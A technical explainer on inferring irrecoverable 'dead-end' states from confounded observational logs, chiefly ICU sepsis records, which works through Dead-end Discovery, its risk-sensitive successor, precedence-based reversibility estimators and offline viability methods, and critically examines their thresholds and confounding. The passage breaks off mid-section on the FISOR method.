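# Inferring irrecoverable states from confounded observational logs

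## What an irrecoverable state is and what a log records

An irrecoverable state is one from which no course of action leads back to a good outcome. A patient, a machine, a fishery or a half-solved puzzle can be in such a state. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions, usually call it a dead-end. Where trial and error would kill people, they look for dead-ends in historical records. The people whose actions were recorded chose them by rules they never wrote down, often using information that was not recorded. This makes it hard to tell whether a state was irrecoverable or whether nobody took the actions that would have led to recovery.

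Suppose a hospital reviews ten years of intensive-care files and finds 200 patients who at some point had the same combination of very low blood pressure and failing kidneys. All 200 died. Any of four explanations could account for the same number of deaths. The condition may be hopeless. The doctors may have given all 200 patients the same drug when another drug would have saved some of them. They may have used the other drug, but only on patients who were already dying of something the files do not mention. Or they may have believed the condition was hopeless and withdrawn treatment, and the patients then died, as the doctors expected.

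### States, actions and policies

In *ICU-Sepsis*, Choudhary, Gupta and Thomas (2024) built a mathematical model from real files of this sort. They divided the stays of about 17,000 patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, into four-hour blocks and sorted the blocks into 713 clusters by vital signs, laboratory values and similar measurements. A patient's *state* during a block is the cluster that block belongs to. An *action* is the combination of intravenous fluid and vasopressor (a drug that raises blood pressure) that clinicians gave during the block. Each had five possible doses, which makes 25 combinations. A *trajectory* is one patient's whole sequence of states and actions, about 13 blocks long on average. It ends at a *terminal state*, here survival or death within 90 days, and about 77% of the trajectories ended in survival. A *log* is a fixed collection of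 trajectories that the analyst cannot add to.

A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The *best recovery probability* of a state $s$ is the highest chance of recovery that any policy could achieve from there:

$$R^*(s) = \max_{\pi} \Pr(\text{recovery} \mid \text{start in } s, \text{ follow } \pi)$$

The maximum ranges over every rule $\pi$, including rules that use information missing from the log. A state is irrecoverable if $R^*(s) = 0$. No finite set of records can distinguish a chance of zero from a chance of one in a million, so in practice analysts call a state irrecoverable if $R^*(s)$ is below some small threshold, which they need to state. Two analysts who agree about every fact can classify the same patient differently if one uses a threshold of 1% and the other uses 10%.

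Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021), in *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, who designed an algorithm to find dead-ends in intensive-care data, use the strict version: death follows with probability one, whatever the future treatments. That agrees with $R^*(s) = 0$ wherever every trajectory must end in either recovery or death. If the state also contains everything relevant to what happens next, the best recovery probability obeys a recursion,

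$$R^*(s) = \max_{a} \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s, a)\, R^*(s')$$

where $p(s' \mid s, a)$ is the chance that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and $R^*$ is 1 at recovery and 0 at death. No term of the sum is ever negative. So $R^*(s)$ can be zero only if every available action leads, with certainty, to death or to another state whose own value is zero. One action with a one-in-fifty chance of reaching a state with some hope is enough to make $s$ recoverable in the strict sense.

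### Terminal, irreversible, dead-end, or merely never escaped

People often run four different notions together when they speak of a point of no return.

The log labels terminal states, where trajectories end, but not dead-ends. As Fatemi and colleagues point out, a patient may enter a dead-end long before the trajectory ends, and the clinicians go on choosing doses that can no longer make a difference. Even the label "death" needs interpreting, because in Fatemi and colleagues' data it marks the last recorded point of a patient who did not survive, which can be hours or days before biological death. The label also covers cases in which staff disconnected life support or the patient asked for treatment to stop.

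An irreversible transition is a step after which nothing brings back the earlier state. Ferret (2021), in *Self-Supervised Reversibility-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, contrasts a glass that falls from a table and shatters with a rubber ball that bounces back up. *Learning to Undo* (2025) estimates the chance that the earlier state recurs within K steps of an action by keeping a running average of whether it did. That chance depends on what the program does during those steps, so a program that never tried to go back would score almost every action as irreversible.

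An irreversible step can still be a good one, as when an amputation saves a life. In Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and cannot pull them, Ferret estimates that about half of all levels require at least one irreversible push, for instance because a target lies against a wall. Such a push does not create a dead-end, but pushing a box into the wrong corner does, because no later moves can solve the level.

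A dead-end can also exist where every step is reversible. In a sliding puzzle, with numbered tiles and one empty cell, the player can undo any slide, and *PACE* (2026) concludes that a wrong move only wastes time. But it also notes that, from any starting arrangement, slides can reach only half of all conceivable arrangements. If someone takes two tiles out of a solvable puzzle and swaps them, the puzzle no longer has a solution, although every slide is still reversible.

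That leaves the state which the recorded decision-makers never escaped. This is a fact about them as much as about the state. Write $R^{b}(s)$ for the chance of recovery under the policy that the doctors actually followed. Since theirs is one policy among many,

$$R^{b}(s) \le R^*(s)$$

and the 200 deaths are direct evidence only about the left-hand side. They put no ceiling on the right-hand side until the analyst adds some assumption about the actions that the doctors did not take.

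### One recovery against any number of deaths

A state is recoverable if some policy leads to recovery and irrecoverable if none does, so the two claims need very different evidence. If one of the 200 patients had walked out of the hospital, that patient's file would be a *witness*, meaning a recorded recovery. It would show that recovery was possible in at least that case, even if the analyst didn't know why the doctors acted as they did.

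A witness may not prove that a state is recoverable. A clerk may have entered the wrong outcome. The state is a cluster of patients who resemble one another on 47 measurements, and the survivor may have differed from the rest in some way that was not measured. Under the practical definition, a single recovery may also be insufficient, because it shows that the chance of recovery was above zero but not necessarily above 1%. An analyst also cannot safely construct a witness by combining different patients' records. If one patient moved from state A to state B, and another recovered from B, it does not follow that the first could have recovered too, unless B means the same thing for both of them.

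If 200 patients received an action and died, that is evidence about the action, and 2,000 such deaths would be better evidence. Neither number is evidence about an action that nobody took, unless the analyst brings in outside knowledge, such as that the untried dose lies between two doses that failed and that the drug's effect changes smoothly with dose.

A proof that no way back exists is possible where the rules are fully known. Such proofs are familiar in automated planning, where a computer searches for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning* (2025) describes how to prove that no plan exists below a given cost. The proof uses a property that is true at the start, that no action can destroy, and that is false at every goal state within that cost limit. In the sliding puzzle, a certain odd-or-even property of the arrangement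 works because no slide changes it. One path is enough to show that a plan exists, but a proof that none exists has to cover every action in every state that has the property. Nobody has a complete set of rules for sepsis, and a log is a poor substitute because it covers only what people did.

Epidemiologists face the same difficulty with single decisions. In *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data*, Igelström, Craig and colleagues (2022) list four types of person, including the "doomed", who would have the bad outcome with or without the exposure. Nobody can know that a specific person is doomed, because nobody can observe the same person both with and without the exposure under the same circumstances. Calling a patient's state a dead-end makes the same kind of claim about every possible sequence of future treatments.

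### Which actions the log covers

The *behaviour policy* is the rule the recorded decision-makers used to choose their actions, and it is usually unknown. An analyst can estimate how often they took each action in each recorded state by counting, but cannot see why they chose it. An action is *supported* in a state if they took it there often enough for the analyst to make a usable estimate of its results from the log.

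Choudhary and colleagues require a pair of a state and an action to occur more than 20 times. *Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?* (Alif, Mustari and Afrin, 2026) reports that only 2,238 of the 17,825 pairs in their model meet this threshold, or about three of the 25 actions in a typical state. When Choudhary and colleagues lowered the threshold to more than 5, the share of patients saved by the best policy in the model rose from 88% to 96%. They consider 96% unreasonably high, since only 77% of patients actually survived, and suspect that the policy exploited rare treatments that had turned out well by chance. A low threshold can therefore make recovery seem possible from states where it is not, while a high one excludes some real routes to recovery.

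A model builder has to make an assumption about the remaining 15,587 pairs. Alif and colleagues compared two assumptions, first that an unsupported action works like the average of the supported actions in the same state, and second that it kills the patient at once. A policy that picks among the 25 actions at random saves 78% of patients under the first assumption and 1% under the second. If the unsupported actions were as good as possible, it would save 99.7%. All three assumptions fit the supported part of the log equally well. The survival rate of the clinicians' own estimated policy also depends on the assumption, because that policy takes at least one unsupported action in 48% of stays. The rate is 78% under the first assumption and 42% under the second.

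If even one action is unsupported in a state, the log contains too little evidence to rule out that the action cures, so the log alone can't establish that the state is irrecoverable. Whether more records would help depends on why the action is missing. Igelström and colleagues distinguish combinations of state and action that are absent from a sample by chance, which a larger sample may supply, from combinations that never occur, such as a drug that doctors never prescribe to patients with a particular contraindication. More records from the same hospital would not fill the second kind of gap.

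### Observing an action and setting it

Even plentiful records of an action can mislead if there is a *hidden confounder*, an unrecorded factor that influenced both the action chosen and what happened next. Intensive care has many hidden confounders. In *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding*, Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2020) observe that little of what clinicians learn from looking at patients and talking to them ends up as coded data. Their example is undiagnosed heart failure, which can complicate sepsis and also delay its diagnosis, and therefore the antibiotics.

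The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the notation do(*a*) for setting an action, as opposed to observing that someone took it. *Epidemiology, genetic epidemiology and Mendelian randomisation* illustrates the difference with stained fingers. They predict lung cancer, because they are a sign of smoking, but scrubbing the stains off does nothing to the risk. Da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning*, write the two quantities side by side. For recovery, with $u$ standing for the possible values of the hidden confounder, they become

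$$P(\text{recovery} \mid s, a) = \sum_u P(\text{recovery} \mid s, a, u)\, P(u \mid s, a)$$

$$P(\text{recovery} \mid s, \text{do}(a)) = \sum_u P(\text{recovery} \mid s, a, u)\, P(u \mid s)$$

The two lines differ only in the last factor. The first line averages over the kinds of patient who received the action, while the second averages over all patients in the state. If doctors reserve an aggressive treatment for patients they sense are gravely ill, the treatment can look harmful in the log even though it helps. If doctors never gave the treatment to the patients it would have saved, the first line can be zero even though the second is not.

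Moving from the first quantity to the second takes information beyond the correlation itself. *Causal attribution from retrospective data in Canada's woodland caribou system* makes this point for ecology, where the alternative to an experiment is an explicit model of what causes what, unobserved common causes included. For sequences of decisions, Namkoong and colleagues state two conditions under which a log suffices:

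- *Overlap.* Wherever the policy under evaluation might take an action, the behaviour policy sometimes took it too, given the same recorded history.
- *Sequential ignorability.* Given the recorded history, the choice of action was independent of what would have happened under each alternative. In other words, there were no hidden confounders.

With both in place, an analyst can evaluate a policy that nobody followed by reweighting the trajectories that exist:

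$$\Pr\nolimits_{\pi}(\text{recovery}) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, Y \prod_{t} \frac{\pi(A_t \mid H_t)}{b(A_t \mid H_t)} \right]$$

Here $Y$ is 1 if the patient recovered and 0 otherwise, $H_t$ is the recorded history up to time $t$, $A_t$ is the action taken at time $t$, and $b$ is the behaviour policy. The formula gives a trajectory more weight if the new policy would have chosen its actions more often than the doctors did. If $Y$ is zero in every trajectory, the average is zero for every policy the formula can evaluate. So "nobody recovered" implies "nobody could have recovered" if overlap holds for all possible actions, there are no hidden confounders, and the log is unlimited in size.

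Real logs fall short of this. Their limited size alone is a problem, since a particular course of ten actions, each of which the doctors chose half the time, appears in about one trajectory in a thousand. *Target trial emulation shows that supported causal effects of religious attendance* notes that overlap is the only standard condition for causal inference that an analyst can check directly against the data. Whether there are hidden confounders is a matter of judgement, and Namkoong and colleagues consider that observational problems with an unknown behaviour policy almost always have them. *Confounding-Robust Fitted-Q-Iteration under Observed Markovian Marginals* (2023) warns that analysts can create hidden confounders themselves through the common practice of building simplified states from health records. For example, kidney function affects the later course of diabetes. If the doctors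 took it into account and the analyst leaves it out of the state, it becomes a hidden confounder even though the hospital recorded it.

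## Estimating dead-ends with two value functions

Dead-end Discovery, the algorithm that Fatemi and colleagues designed for intensive-care records, estimates a quantity very close to the best recovery probability. It adapts an earlier method of Fatemi's for programs that learn by trial and error. Fatemi and colleagues looked for treatments to avoid instead of the best treatment, because finding the best one requires knowing how every alternative would have turned out. A log may hold enough evidence to warn against a treatment that often ended badly in similar patients, even when the best treatment is unknown.

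### Two rewards and no discounting

A *value function* gives the total reward a decision-maker can expect after taking a given action in a given state and then acting as well as possible. Dead-end Discovery learns two value functions from the same log. The death value, $Q_D^*(s,a)$, uses a reward of −1 on a step that ends in death and 0 on every other step. The recovery value, $Q_R^*(s,a)$, uses a reward of +1 on a step that ends in recovery and 0 otherwise.

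Reinforcement learning usually discounts the future by multiplying a reward by, say, 0.99 for each step of delay. A certain death twenty steps away would then count as −0.82, the same as an immediate 82% risk of death. Fatemi and colleagues apply no discount, so a trajectory that ends in death totals exactly −1 however long it takes, and one that ends in recovery totals 0. The expected total is therefore minus the chance of death:

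$$Q_D^*(s,a) = -\min_{\pi} \Pr(\text{death} \mid \text{take } a \text{ in } s, \text{ then follow } \pi)$$

Adding 1 to $Q_D^*(s,a)$ gives the best remaining chance of survival after the action. The death value of a state is the death value of its best action, $V_D^*(s) = \max_a Q_D^*(s,a)$. If every stay ends in either recovery or death, then $R^*(s) = 1 + V_D^*(s)$.

A state is a dead-end if and only if all its actions have a death value of exactly −1. Every trajectory from a dead-end ends in death, so every action there has a death value of −1. Conversely, if every action has a death value of −1, death is certain under every policy.

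For actions that leave some hope, the death value combines three ways of dying:

$$Q_D^* = -\left(F_D + P_D + M_D\right)$$

$P_D$ is the chance that the action leads directly to a dead-end, and $F_D$ is the chance that it causes immediate death. $M_D$ is the chance that the patient reaches a state from which recovery is possible but later dies despite the best possible care. Fatemi and colleagues prove that some threshold separates the hopeless actions from all the others. The proof does not give the threshold's value, and they note that it could be very close to −1. For example, an action that leads to recovery once in a million times has a death value of −0.999999.

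If every stay must end in one of the two outcomes, the exact recovery value equals $1 + Q_D^*$ and adds no information. It is still useful for checking estimates, because two separately trained networks will make partly different errors. The recovery value is 0 at a dead-end, so a clearly high estimate is a reason to stop suspecting that a state is one. A low estimate does not confirm a dead-end, because dangerous but recoverable states can also have low recovery values.

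The rule for avoiding treatments caps how often a policy may choose an action:

$$\pi(s,a) \le 1 + Q_D^*(s,a)$$

The cap is meant to guarantee what Fatemi and colleagues call treatment security. If an action leads to death or a dead-end with a probability of at least λ, a secure policy chooses it with a probability of at most 1 − λ. For example, if that risk is 80%, the policy chooses the action at most 20% of the time. Because $M_D$ is never negative, $1 + Q_D^*$ is never larger than $1 - (P_D + F_D)$, so any policy that stays within the cap is secure. A secure policy may still be poor, because the cap lets it choose a treatment with a 40% risk of death up to 60% of the time, even if a much safer one is available.

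### A three-state example

Suppose a patient can be in state A, B or C, and doctors have two drugs.

| State | Drug | What happens next | Death value | Recovery value (also the cap) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 1 | 50% stay in C, 50% die | −1 | 0 |
| C | 2 | All die | −1 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 30% recover, 70% move to C | −0.7 | 0.3 |
| B | 2 | 90% move to C, 10% die | −1 | 0 |
| A | 1 | 50% recover, 40% move to B, 10% move to C | −0.38 | 0.62 |
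| A | 2 | 80% recover, 20% die | −0.2 | 0.8 |

The calculation runs backwards from C, where drug 2 kills at once. Drug 1 can keep the patient alive in C for days, but its value $v$ satisfies $v = 0.5v + 0.5 \times (-1)$, which gives −1. C is therefore a dead-end. In B, drug 2 leads only to C or to death, so its value is also −1. Drug 1 has a value of 0.7 × (−1) = −0.7, so B is not a dead-end. In A, drug 1 has a value of 0.4 × (−0.7) + 0.1 × (−1) = −0.38. Of that risk, 0.10 comes from going straight into the dead-end and 0.28 from passing through B.

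In state A, the caps on the two action probabilities are 62% and 80%, and many policies satisfy both. In state B, the caps are 30% and zero. No policy can satisfy these, because the two probabilities must add up to one. The same is true in any dead-end, where every cap is zero. In such states, the values can serve only as a warning.

Now suppose the doctors in the log always gave drug 2 in B. The log then contains nothing about drug 1 in B, so drug 1's value there stays at whatever the program assumed at the start. If the program starts every value at −1, B looks like a dead-end. Fatemi and colleagues acknowledge that this start makes every untried pair of state and treatment look like a dead-end. If the program starts every value at 0, drug 1 looks perfectly safe in B, which is also compatible with the log. That error spreads to A, where drug 1 gets a value of −0.1 and appears better than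 drug 2.

The starting value also affects how much data the method needs. Microsoft's *Using reinforcement learning to identify high-risk states and treatments in healthcare*, a summary for general readers, describes the method as provably needing exponentially less data than standard ones. The argument is that a dead-end leads only to other dead-ends or to death, so a program can learn its value without learning about the rest of the problem. But Fatemi and colleagues state this result for a table of values that start at −1, so part of the reduction comes from assuming that an untried treatment is hopeless until the data show otherwise.

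Fatemi and colleagues first tested the method in Life-Gate, a simulated grid in which a program can move in four directions or stand still. Once the program enters a certain zone, it drifts towards a "death gate" whatever it does, with a 70% chance of moving one cell at each step. Thresholds of −0.7 on the death value and 0.7 on the recovery value separated most of the zone from the rest of the grid. A few cells were misclassified because training had stopped early. The researchers could identify these errors because they had drawn the zone themselves.

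### The sepsis study

For real patients, they used MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care records from the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, covering 2001 to 2012. They selected 19,611 adults with presumed sepsis, of whom 1,881 died. The records have 44 variables, averaged over four-hour steps, and 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses, like those in ICU-Sepsis. According to Microsoft, the window ran from 24 hours before the presumed onset of sepsis to 48 hours after.

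A neural network trained to predict the next set of measurements compressed each patient's history into 64 numbers, which served as the state. Two more networks, one for each value function, then estimated the values of all 25 treatments in that state. Training used 75% of the patients and validation another 5%. The results come from the remaining 20% (2,660 survivors and 282 non-survivors).

A treatment gets a red flag if its estimated death value is below −0.25 and its estimated recovery value is below 0.75. A state gets a red flag if the median of each value across the 25 treatments is below the same threshold. Yellow flags, meant as an earlier and less certain warning, use thresholds of −0.15 and 0.85. The results for red flags are below.

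| Time before the end of the record | Non-survivors, treatment flagged | Non-survivors, state flagged | Survivors, treatment flagged | Survivors, state flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 hours | 2.7% | 2.7% | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| 24 hours | 12.2% | 10.6% | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| 4 hours | 20.1% | 22.0% | 0.5% | 0.3% |

Fatemi and colleagues treat the survivors' columns as false positive rates. These rates are low, but survivors outnumbered non-survivors by more than nine to one. In the test group, 2.7% of the 282 non-survivors is at most seven people, and 0.2% of the survivors could be as many as six. Red flags two days before the end may therefore have marked nearly as many patients who lived as patients who died. The flags become more selective nearer the end, but four hours before it, 78% of non-survivors were still in states without a red flag.

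The two networks often flagged different states, although perfectly trained networks would flag exactly the same ones because −0.25 and 0.75 are the same cut-off on two scales. At 48 hours, the death network flagged 5.4% of non-survivors and the recovery network flagged 4.3%, but only 2.7% were flagged by both. Requiring both networks to flag a state reduced errors. At 24 hours, it cut flagged survivors from 0.4% with the death network alone to 0.1%, while flagged non-survivors fell only from 13.0% to 10.6%. But both networks learned from the same log and the same compressed states, so if the log lacks a treatment that would have worked, both can wrongly flag the same state.

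*Machine-learning system flags remedies that might do more harm than good*, a news article from MIT's electrical engineering and computer science department, reports that about 12% of the treatments given to patients who died "were detrimental". The flag does not establish that a treatment was detrimental, because a treatment's death value includes the danger the patient was already in. In a true dead-end, every treatment has a value of −1, including harmless ones. A gap between the value of the treatment given and that of the best one available would be evidence of a bad choice. Fatemi and colleagues report such gaps around a patient's first flag, but only for a selected group and only according to the networks' own estimates.

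### From −1 to −0.25

Under the theorem, a state is a dead-end when even the best action has a death value of −1, but a state is red-flagged when the median action has an estimated value of −0.25. If the estimates were exact, half of the treatments in a flagged state could still leave the patient with a better than 75% chance of survival, and twelve of them could be completely safe.

Fatemi and colleagues used the median because the highest of 25 noisy estimates is often one that has erred upwards, typically for a treatment with little data. A single such error would hide a real dead-end. The median is less sensitive to extremes, but it is still affected by the lack of data. In ICU-Sepsis, only about three of the 25 treatments had enough records in a typical state. The two studies define states differently, but if data are similarly sparse in Fatemi and colleagues' study, the median will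 usually be the value of a treatment that doctors seldom or never gave to such patients. The network has to extrapolate that value from other cases.

Fatemi and colleagues also used outcomes to choose the thresholds. They compared histograms of values for survivors and non-survivors in the test group and looked for the cutoff that made the fewest errors of both kinds. They then reported flag rates for the same group, which probably look somewhat better than they would in new patients. A threshold chosen to separate those who died from those who lived is tuned to predict death under the doctors' actual policy, which is $1 - R^b(s)$, and doesn't take the best recovery probability into account.

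Training also distorts the scale. Fatal steps are rare in the data because each non-survivor contributes only one. To make the networks learn from them, the researchers built each training batch from 62 steps drawn from the whole log and 2 from non-survivors' last steps. If stays averaged 13 steps, as they do in ICU-Sepsis, the 62 steps would include about one fatal step every two batches, so the 2 extra steps would make fatal steps roughly five times as common. Suppose one in ten of the recorded steps from some state and treatment ended in death and the rest in recovery. Counting each death five times turns 1 in 10 into 5 in 14, and a correct value of −0.1 becomes −0.36, well past the red threshold. Networks of this kind also tend to overestimate values, and Fatemi and colleagues point out that this produces fewer flags. There is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel, so an estimate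 of −0.25 does not mean a 25% risk of death.

The most serious gap is in how the flags are checked. A flagged survivor rightly counts as a mistake, since that patient's record shows that recovery was possible. About 0.5% of survivors stayed under a red flag for more than eight hours. A flagged non-survivor counts as a success, although the log cannot show that no other treatment would have helped. A non-survivor without a flag counts as a miss, which is unfair to the method if the patient could have been saved, since the flag should then have stayed off. Clinicians' notes that discuss moving a patient to comfort care show only that the clinicians had lost hope, though Fatemi and colleagues cite them as confirming that dead-ends exist.

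### Alerts and verdicts

Fatemi and colleagues acknowledge several of these limits. They write that the networks are probably still extrapolating and that newer methods for learning from fixed data would likely do better. They did not test how the flags vary with patients' demographic characteristics or how the method performs at another hospital, and they left the causal link between treatment and outcome to later work. Even red flags, they write, "should not be interpreted as mathematical dead-ends with full precision". They say the flags are meant to call a clinician's attention to a patient before it is too late and should not be used to refuse admission or treatment. Microsoft goes further and rules out any clinical use without more testing, including tests of how the flags would change clinicians' care.

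This is a good answer to the worry that a hospital might abandon flagged patients. An alert only has to identify patients in danger, so a threshold of −0.25 makes more sense than −1. An alert is most useful when the patient is *not* in a dead-end, because nothing the clinician does can save a patient who is in one. Fatemi and colleagues make the same point about Life-Gate, where the cells next to the dead-end zone are the ones most worth flagging. But they also claim to have discovered that dead-ends exist in real clinical data, which the modest reading of the flags does not support. The study shows only that some combinations of measurements and treatments preceded death far more often than others.

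### Estimating the worst outcomes

The original method is weak for early warning because an average can look acceptable even when the risk of disaster is substantial. *Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Killian, Parbhoo and Ghassemi, 2023) replaces each average with an estimate of the whole distribution of outcomes. For each treatment, the new program draws 1,000 values from the estimated distribution and averages only the worst fraction α. This average is called the *conditional value at risk*. With α = 0.1 it covers the worst 100 draws, and with α = 1 it is the ordinary average. It can't exceed the ordinary average, so a cap based on it is at least as strict as the original cap, and the guarantee of treatment security still holds.

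In this problem, however, each trajectory totals either −1 or 0. If a treatment carries a risk of death $p$, the exact conditional value at risk is

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha = -\min\left(1, \frac{p}{\alpha}\right)$$

With α = 0.1, a treatment with a 10% risk of death has a value of −1, the same as a treatment that always kills. The threshold of −0.5 that Killian and colleagues use therefore corresponds to a 5% risk of death. If the estimates were exact, lowering α would have the same effect as loosening the threshold, and it could not improve the ranking of patients. The distribution describes the role of chance in a patient's course, not the uncertainty from having little data on a rarely used treatment.

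Their second change was a penalty, known as conservative Q-learning, that lowers the estimated values of actions missing from the data. This caution makes sense for choosing a treatment, because an untried drug may be dangerous. But it biases judgments about whether a state is irrecoverable. The penalty makes untried treatments look worse, so a state in which doctors tried few treatments looks more hopeless than the evidence warrants.

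Killian and colleagues tested the new version on MIMIC-IV, a later database from the same hospital that covers 2008 to 2019. They divided the records of 6,188 patients with sepsis from the medical intensive care unit into hourly steps; 836 of these patients died. They compared methods by the area under the curve, the chance that a method ranks a random non-survivor as more at risk than a random survivor. Random guessing scores 0.5. The original method scored 0.66. Adding either the penalty or the distributions alone raised the score to 0.77, and adding both raised it to 0.79. Either change alone brought most of the gain, which suggests that the original networks had learned poor estimates. A stronger penalty made the results worse, and above a certain strength the new version did worse than the original.

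The comparison also partially replicates the original method, and the results are not encouraging. At its looser, yellow thresholds, the original method never flagged 59% of the patients who died. The numbers below are counts of patients in the test group who received at least one flag, calculated from the percentages that Killian and colleagues report.

| Method | Non-survivors flagged (of 167) | Survivors flagged (of about 1,070) | Share of flagged patients who survived |
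|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68 | 118 | 63% |
| New version, α = 1 | 97 | 175 | 64% |
| New version, α = 0.5 | 129 | 364 | 74% |
| New version, α = 0.1 | 152 | 745 | 83% |

With α = 0.1, the new version misses only 9% of the patients who died, but it flags about 70% of those who lived. Killian and colleagues report that it also warns ten hours earlier on average. They present α as a setting that clinicians can adjust to how many false alarms they will accept. That flexibility is reasonable for an alarm, but they also write that a state which crosses the thresholds "is said to be a dead-end", even though five out of six patients flagged at the most sensitive of these settings left intensive care alive. They make no causal claims about the effects of treatments, and they repeat the warning against using the flags to withhold care.

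*Systematic Rectification of Language Models via Dead-end Analysis* has since applied the approach outside medicine, to language models that write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The bad ending is a finished text that readers would consider toxic, and the method discourages each token in proportion to the chance that it leads to one. Doctors cannot return a patient to the same hour and try the other 24 treatments, but an analyst can test a suspected dead-end directly by having the model complete the same unfinished sentence in hundreds of other ways.

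## Estimating no return from time order and safe continuations

Dead-end Discovery learns from how each trajectory ended. Other estimators use the order in which states occurred, or search the log for safe continuations. An analyst can run these estimators without knowing the behaviour policy, but that policy still affects the results because it determined which actions and states are in the log.

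### Which state came first

Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021), in *There Is No Turning Back*, define the reversibility of an action as the highest chance, over all policies, of returning to the state where the decision-maker took it:

$$\varphi(s,a) = \sup_{\pi} \Pr\nolimits_{\pi}(\text{return to } s \mid \text{take } a \text{ in } s)$$

The action is irreversible if this is zero. Like the best recovery probability, it depends on policies that nobody may have followed. Grinsztajn and colleagues therefore estimate something easier, which they call precedence. With $b$ for the behaviour policy, it is

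$$\psi_b(s,s') = \mathbb{E}_b\left[\mathbf{1}(t' > t) \mid s_t = s,\ s_{t'} = s'\right]$$

The precedence score $\psi_b(s,s')$ is the share of cases in which $s'$ came after $s$, among trajectories that visited both. A value of 0.5 means the two states have no consistent order, and 1 means $s'$ always came later. To estimate the score, a neural network receives two observations from the same trajectory in shuffled order and learns to predict which came first. This requires no rewards or labels. The *empirical reversibility* of a step from $s$ to $s'$ is $\psi_b(s',s)$, or one minus the precedence score.

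Suppose a delivery robot works in three rooms, and the door between rooms A and B opens from both sides. The log contains three trips.

| Trip | Rooms, in order | Share of A–B pairs with A first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C | 1 of 1 |
| 2 | A, A, B, C | 2 of 2 |
| 3 | A, B, B, C | 2 of 2 |

The precedence score is 1, so the step from A to B has an empirical reversibility of 0. The score would be the same if the door locked behind the robot, and a million more trips like these would not change it. A fourth trip of A, B, A would show that the robot can go back. But its share of pairs with A before B is 1 in 2, so the average over the four trips would fall only to 0.875, and the empirical reversibility would rise only to 0.125. In one experiment, Grinsztajn and colleagues rejected every action with an empirical reversibility below 0.2, and this step would still fail that test.

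They prove that the empirical reversibility is at least half the chance of return under the behaviour policy. A very low score is therefore good evidence that the recorded decision-makers seldom went back. To say anything about other policies, they assume that the behaviour policy takes every action in every state with a probability above some $\rho$. Then

$$\bar\varphi_b(s,a) \ge \frac{\rho^K}{2}\, \varphi_K(s,a)$$

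where $\bar\varphi_b$ is the empirical reversibility and $\varphi_K$ is the best possible chance of returning within $K$ steps. The bound weakens quickly. If doctors chose among 25 doses equally often, $\rho$ would be about 0.04, and ruling out a guaranteed return within three steps would take a score below 0.000032. If doctors never give even one of the doses, $\rho$ is zero and the inequality says nothing.

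Grinsztajn and colleagues acknowledge that if a program always visits one state before another, the classifier will probably learn that order even where the environment does not impose it. They assume that the program is still learning, so its policy keeps changing, and that it has an incentive to vary its actions. The programs in their experiments were either still learning or acting at random, so their behaviour varied, and the results are good. In a pole-balancing task, they learned reversibility from a random policy whose attempts lasted 20 steps on average. When they then rejected the actions that scored as hard to reverse, the same random policy kept the pole up almost indefinitely in episodes of up to 50,000 steps. The better of two standard learning programs kept it up for 2,801.

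In an earlier version of the idea, *Learning the Arrow of Time* (Rahaman, Wolf and colleagues, 2019) fits a function that rises as time passes along the recorded trajectories, so that states with more broken vases should get higher values. Rahaman, Wolf and colleagues point out that this would fail on a log of someone who practises kintsugi, the Japanese art of repairing pottery. Pots in that log go from broken to whole, so breaking one would look like a step back in time and carry no penalty. They call such policies "demonic" and use a uniformly random policy instead, although it explores complex environments poorly.

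The repairer's log is more useful for judging recoverability, though, because it contains examples of broken pots being mended. A random policy would almost never mend a pot, so every break in its log would look final. Data from random actions show what is hard to undo by accident, but the best recovery probability depends on what the most skilled policy could do.

Time order also doesn't distinguish a good ending from a bad one. Survivors' trajectories end at discharge as consistently as other patients' end at death, and both endings get a precedence score of 1.

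*Learning to Undo* builds on precedence but replaces the order classifier with its running average of returns. One reason it gives is that a classifier trained on near-deterministic behaviour can systematically mislabel reversible steps as irreversible. The new method also rolls the program back to its previous state when a step turns out much worse than expected. In a grid game beside a cliff, the full method cut falls from an ordinary learner's 2.2 per episode to 0.004. Nearly all of the gain came from the rollback, which an analyst with a fixed log cannot use. With only the penalty for hard-to-reverse steps, the program fell 2.4 times per episode, slightly more often than the ordinary learner.

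Labels can also come from outside the data. Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022), in *When to Ask for Help*, let a learning program ask a person whether it could still get back from a state it had visited. Once a trajectory enters an irreversible state, all its later states are irreversible too, so a binary search finds the crossing point with about ten questions per thousand steps. In a simulated maze with trenches the program could not leave, about 3,260 answers were enough to label 200,000 visited states. The classifier trained on these labels correctly marked the route to the goal as reversible, but it marked everywhere else as irreversible, including regions the program could have left. Xie and colleagues consider this mistake helpful because it kept the program from exploring areas irrelevant to its task, but it makes the classifier inaccurate for identifying irreversible states.

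### Safe continuations

A *viable set* contains the states from which some policy can avoid failure indefinitely. Control theorists have long computed such sets for systems with known equations. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model*, estimate one from a fixed log with a method called FISOR. They start from a function $h(s)$ that is positive when a state violates a safety rule and negative otherwise. The feasibility value of a state is the worst violation along the way under the best policy:

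$$V_h^*(s) = \min_{\pi} \max_{t} h(s_t)$$

A state is feasible if this value is zero or less. To learn it from single steps, FISOR repeatedly updates an estimate for each state and action,

$$Q_h(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\gamma)\,h(s) + \gamma \max\{h(s),\, V_h(s')\}$$

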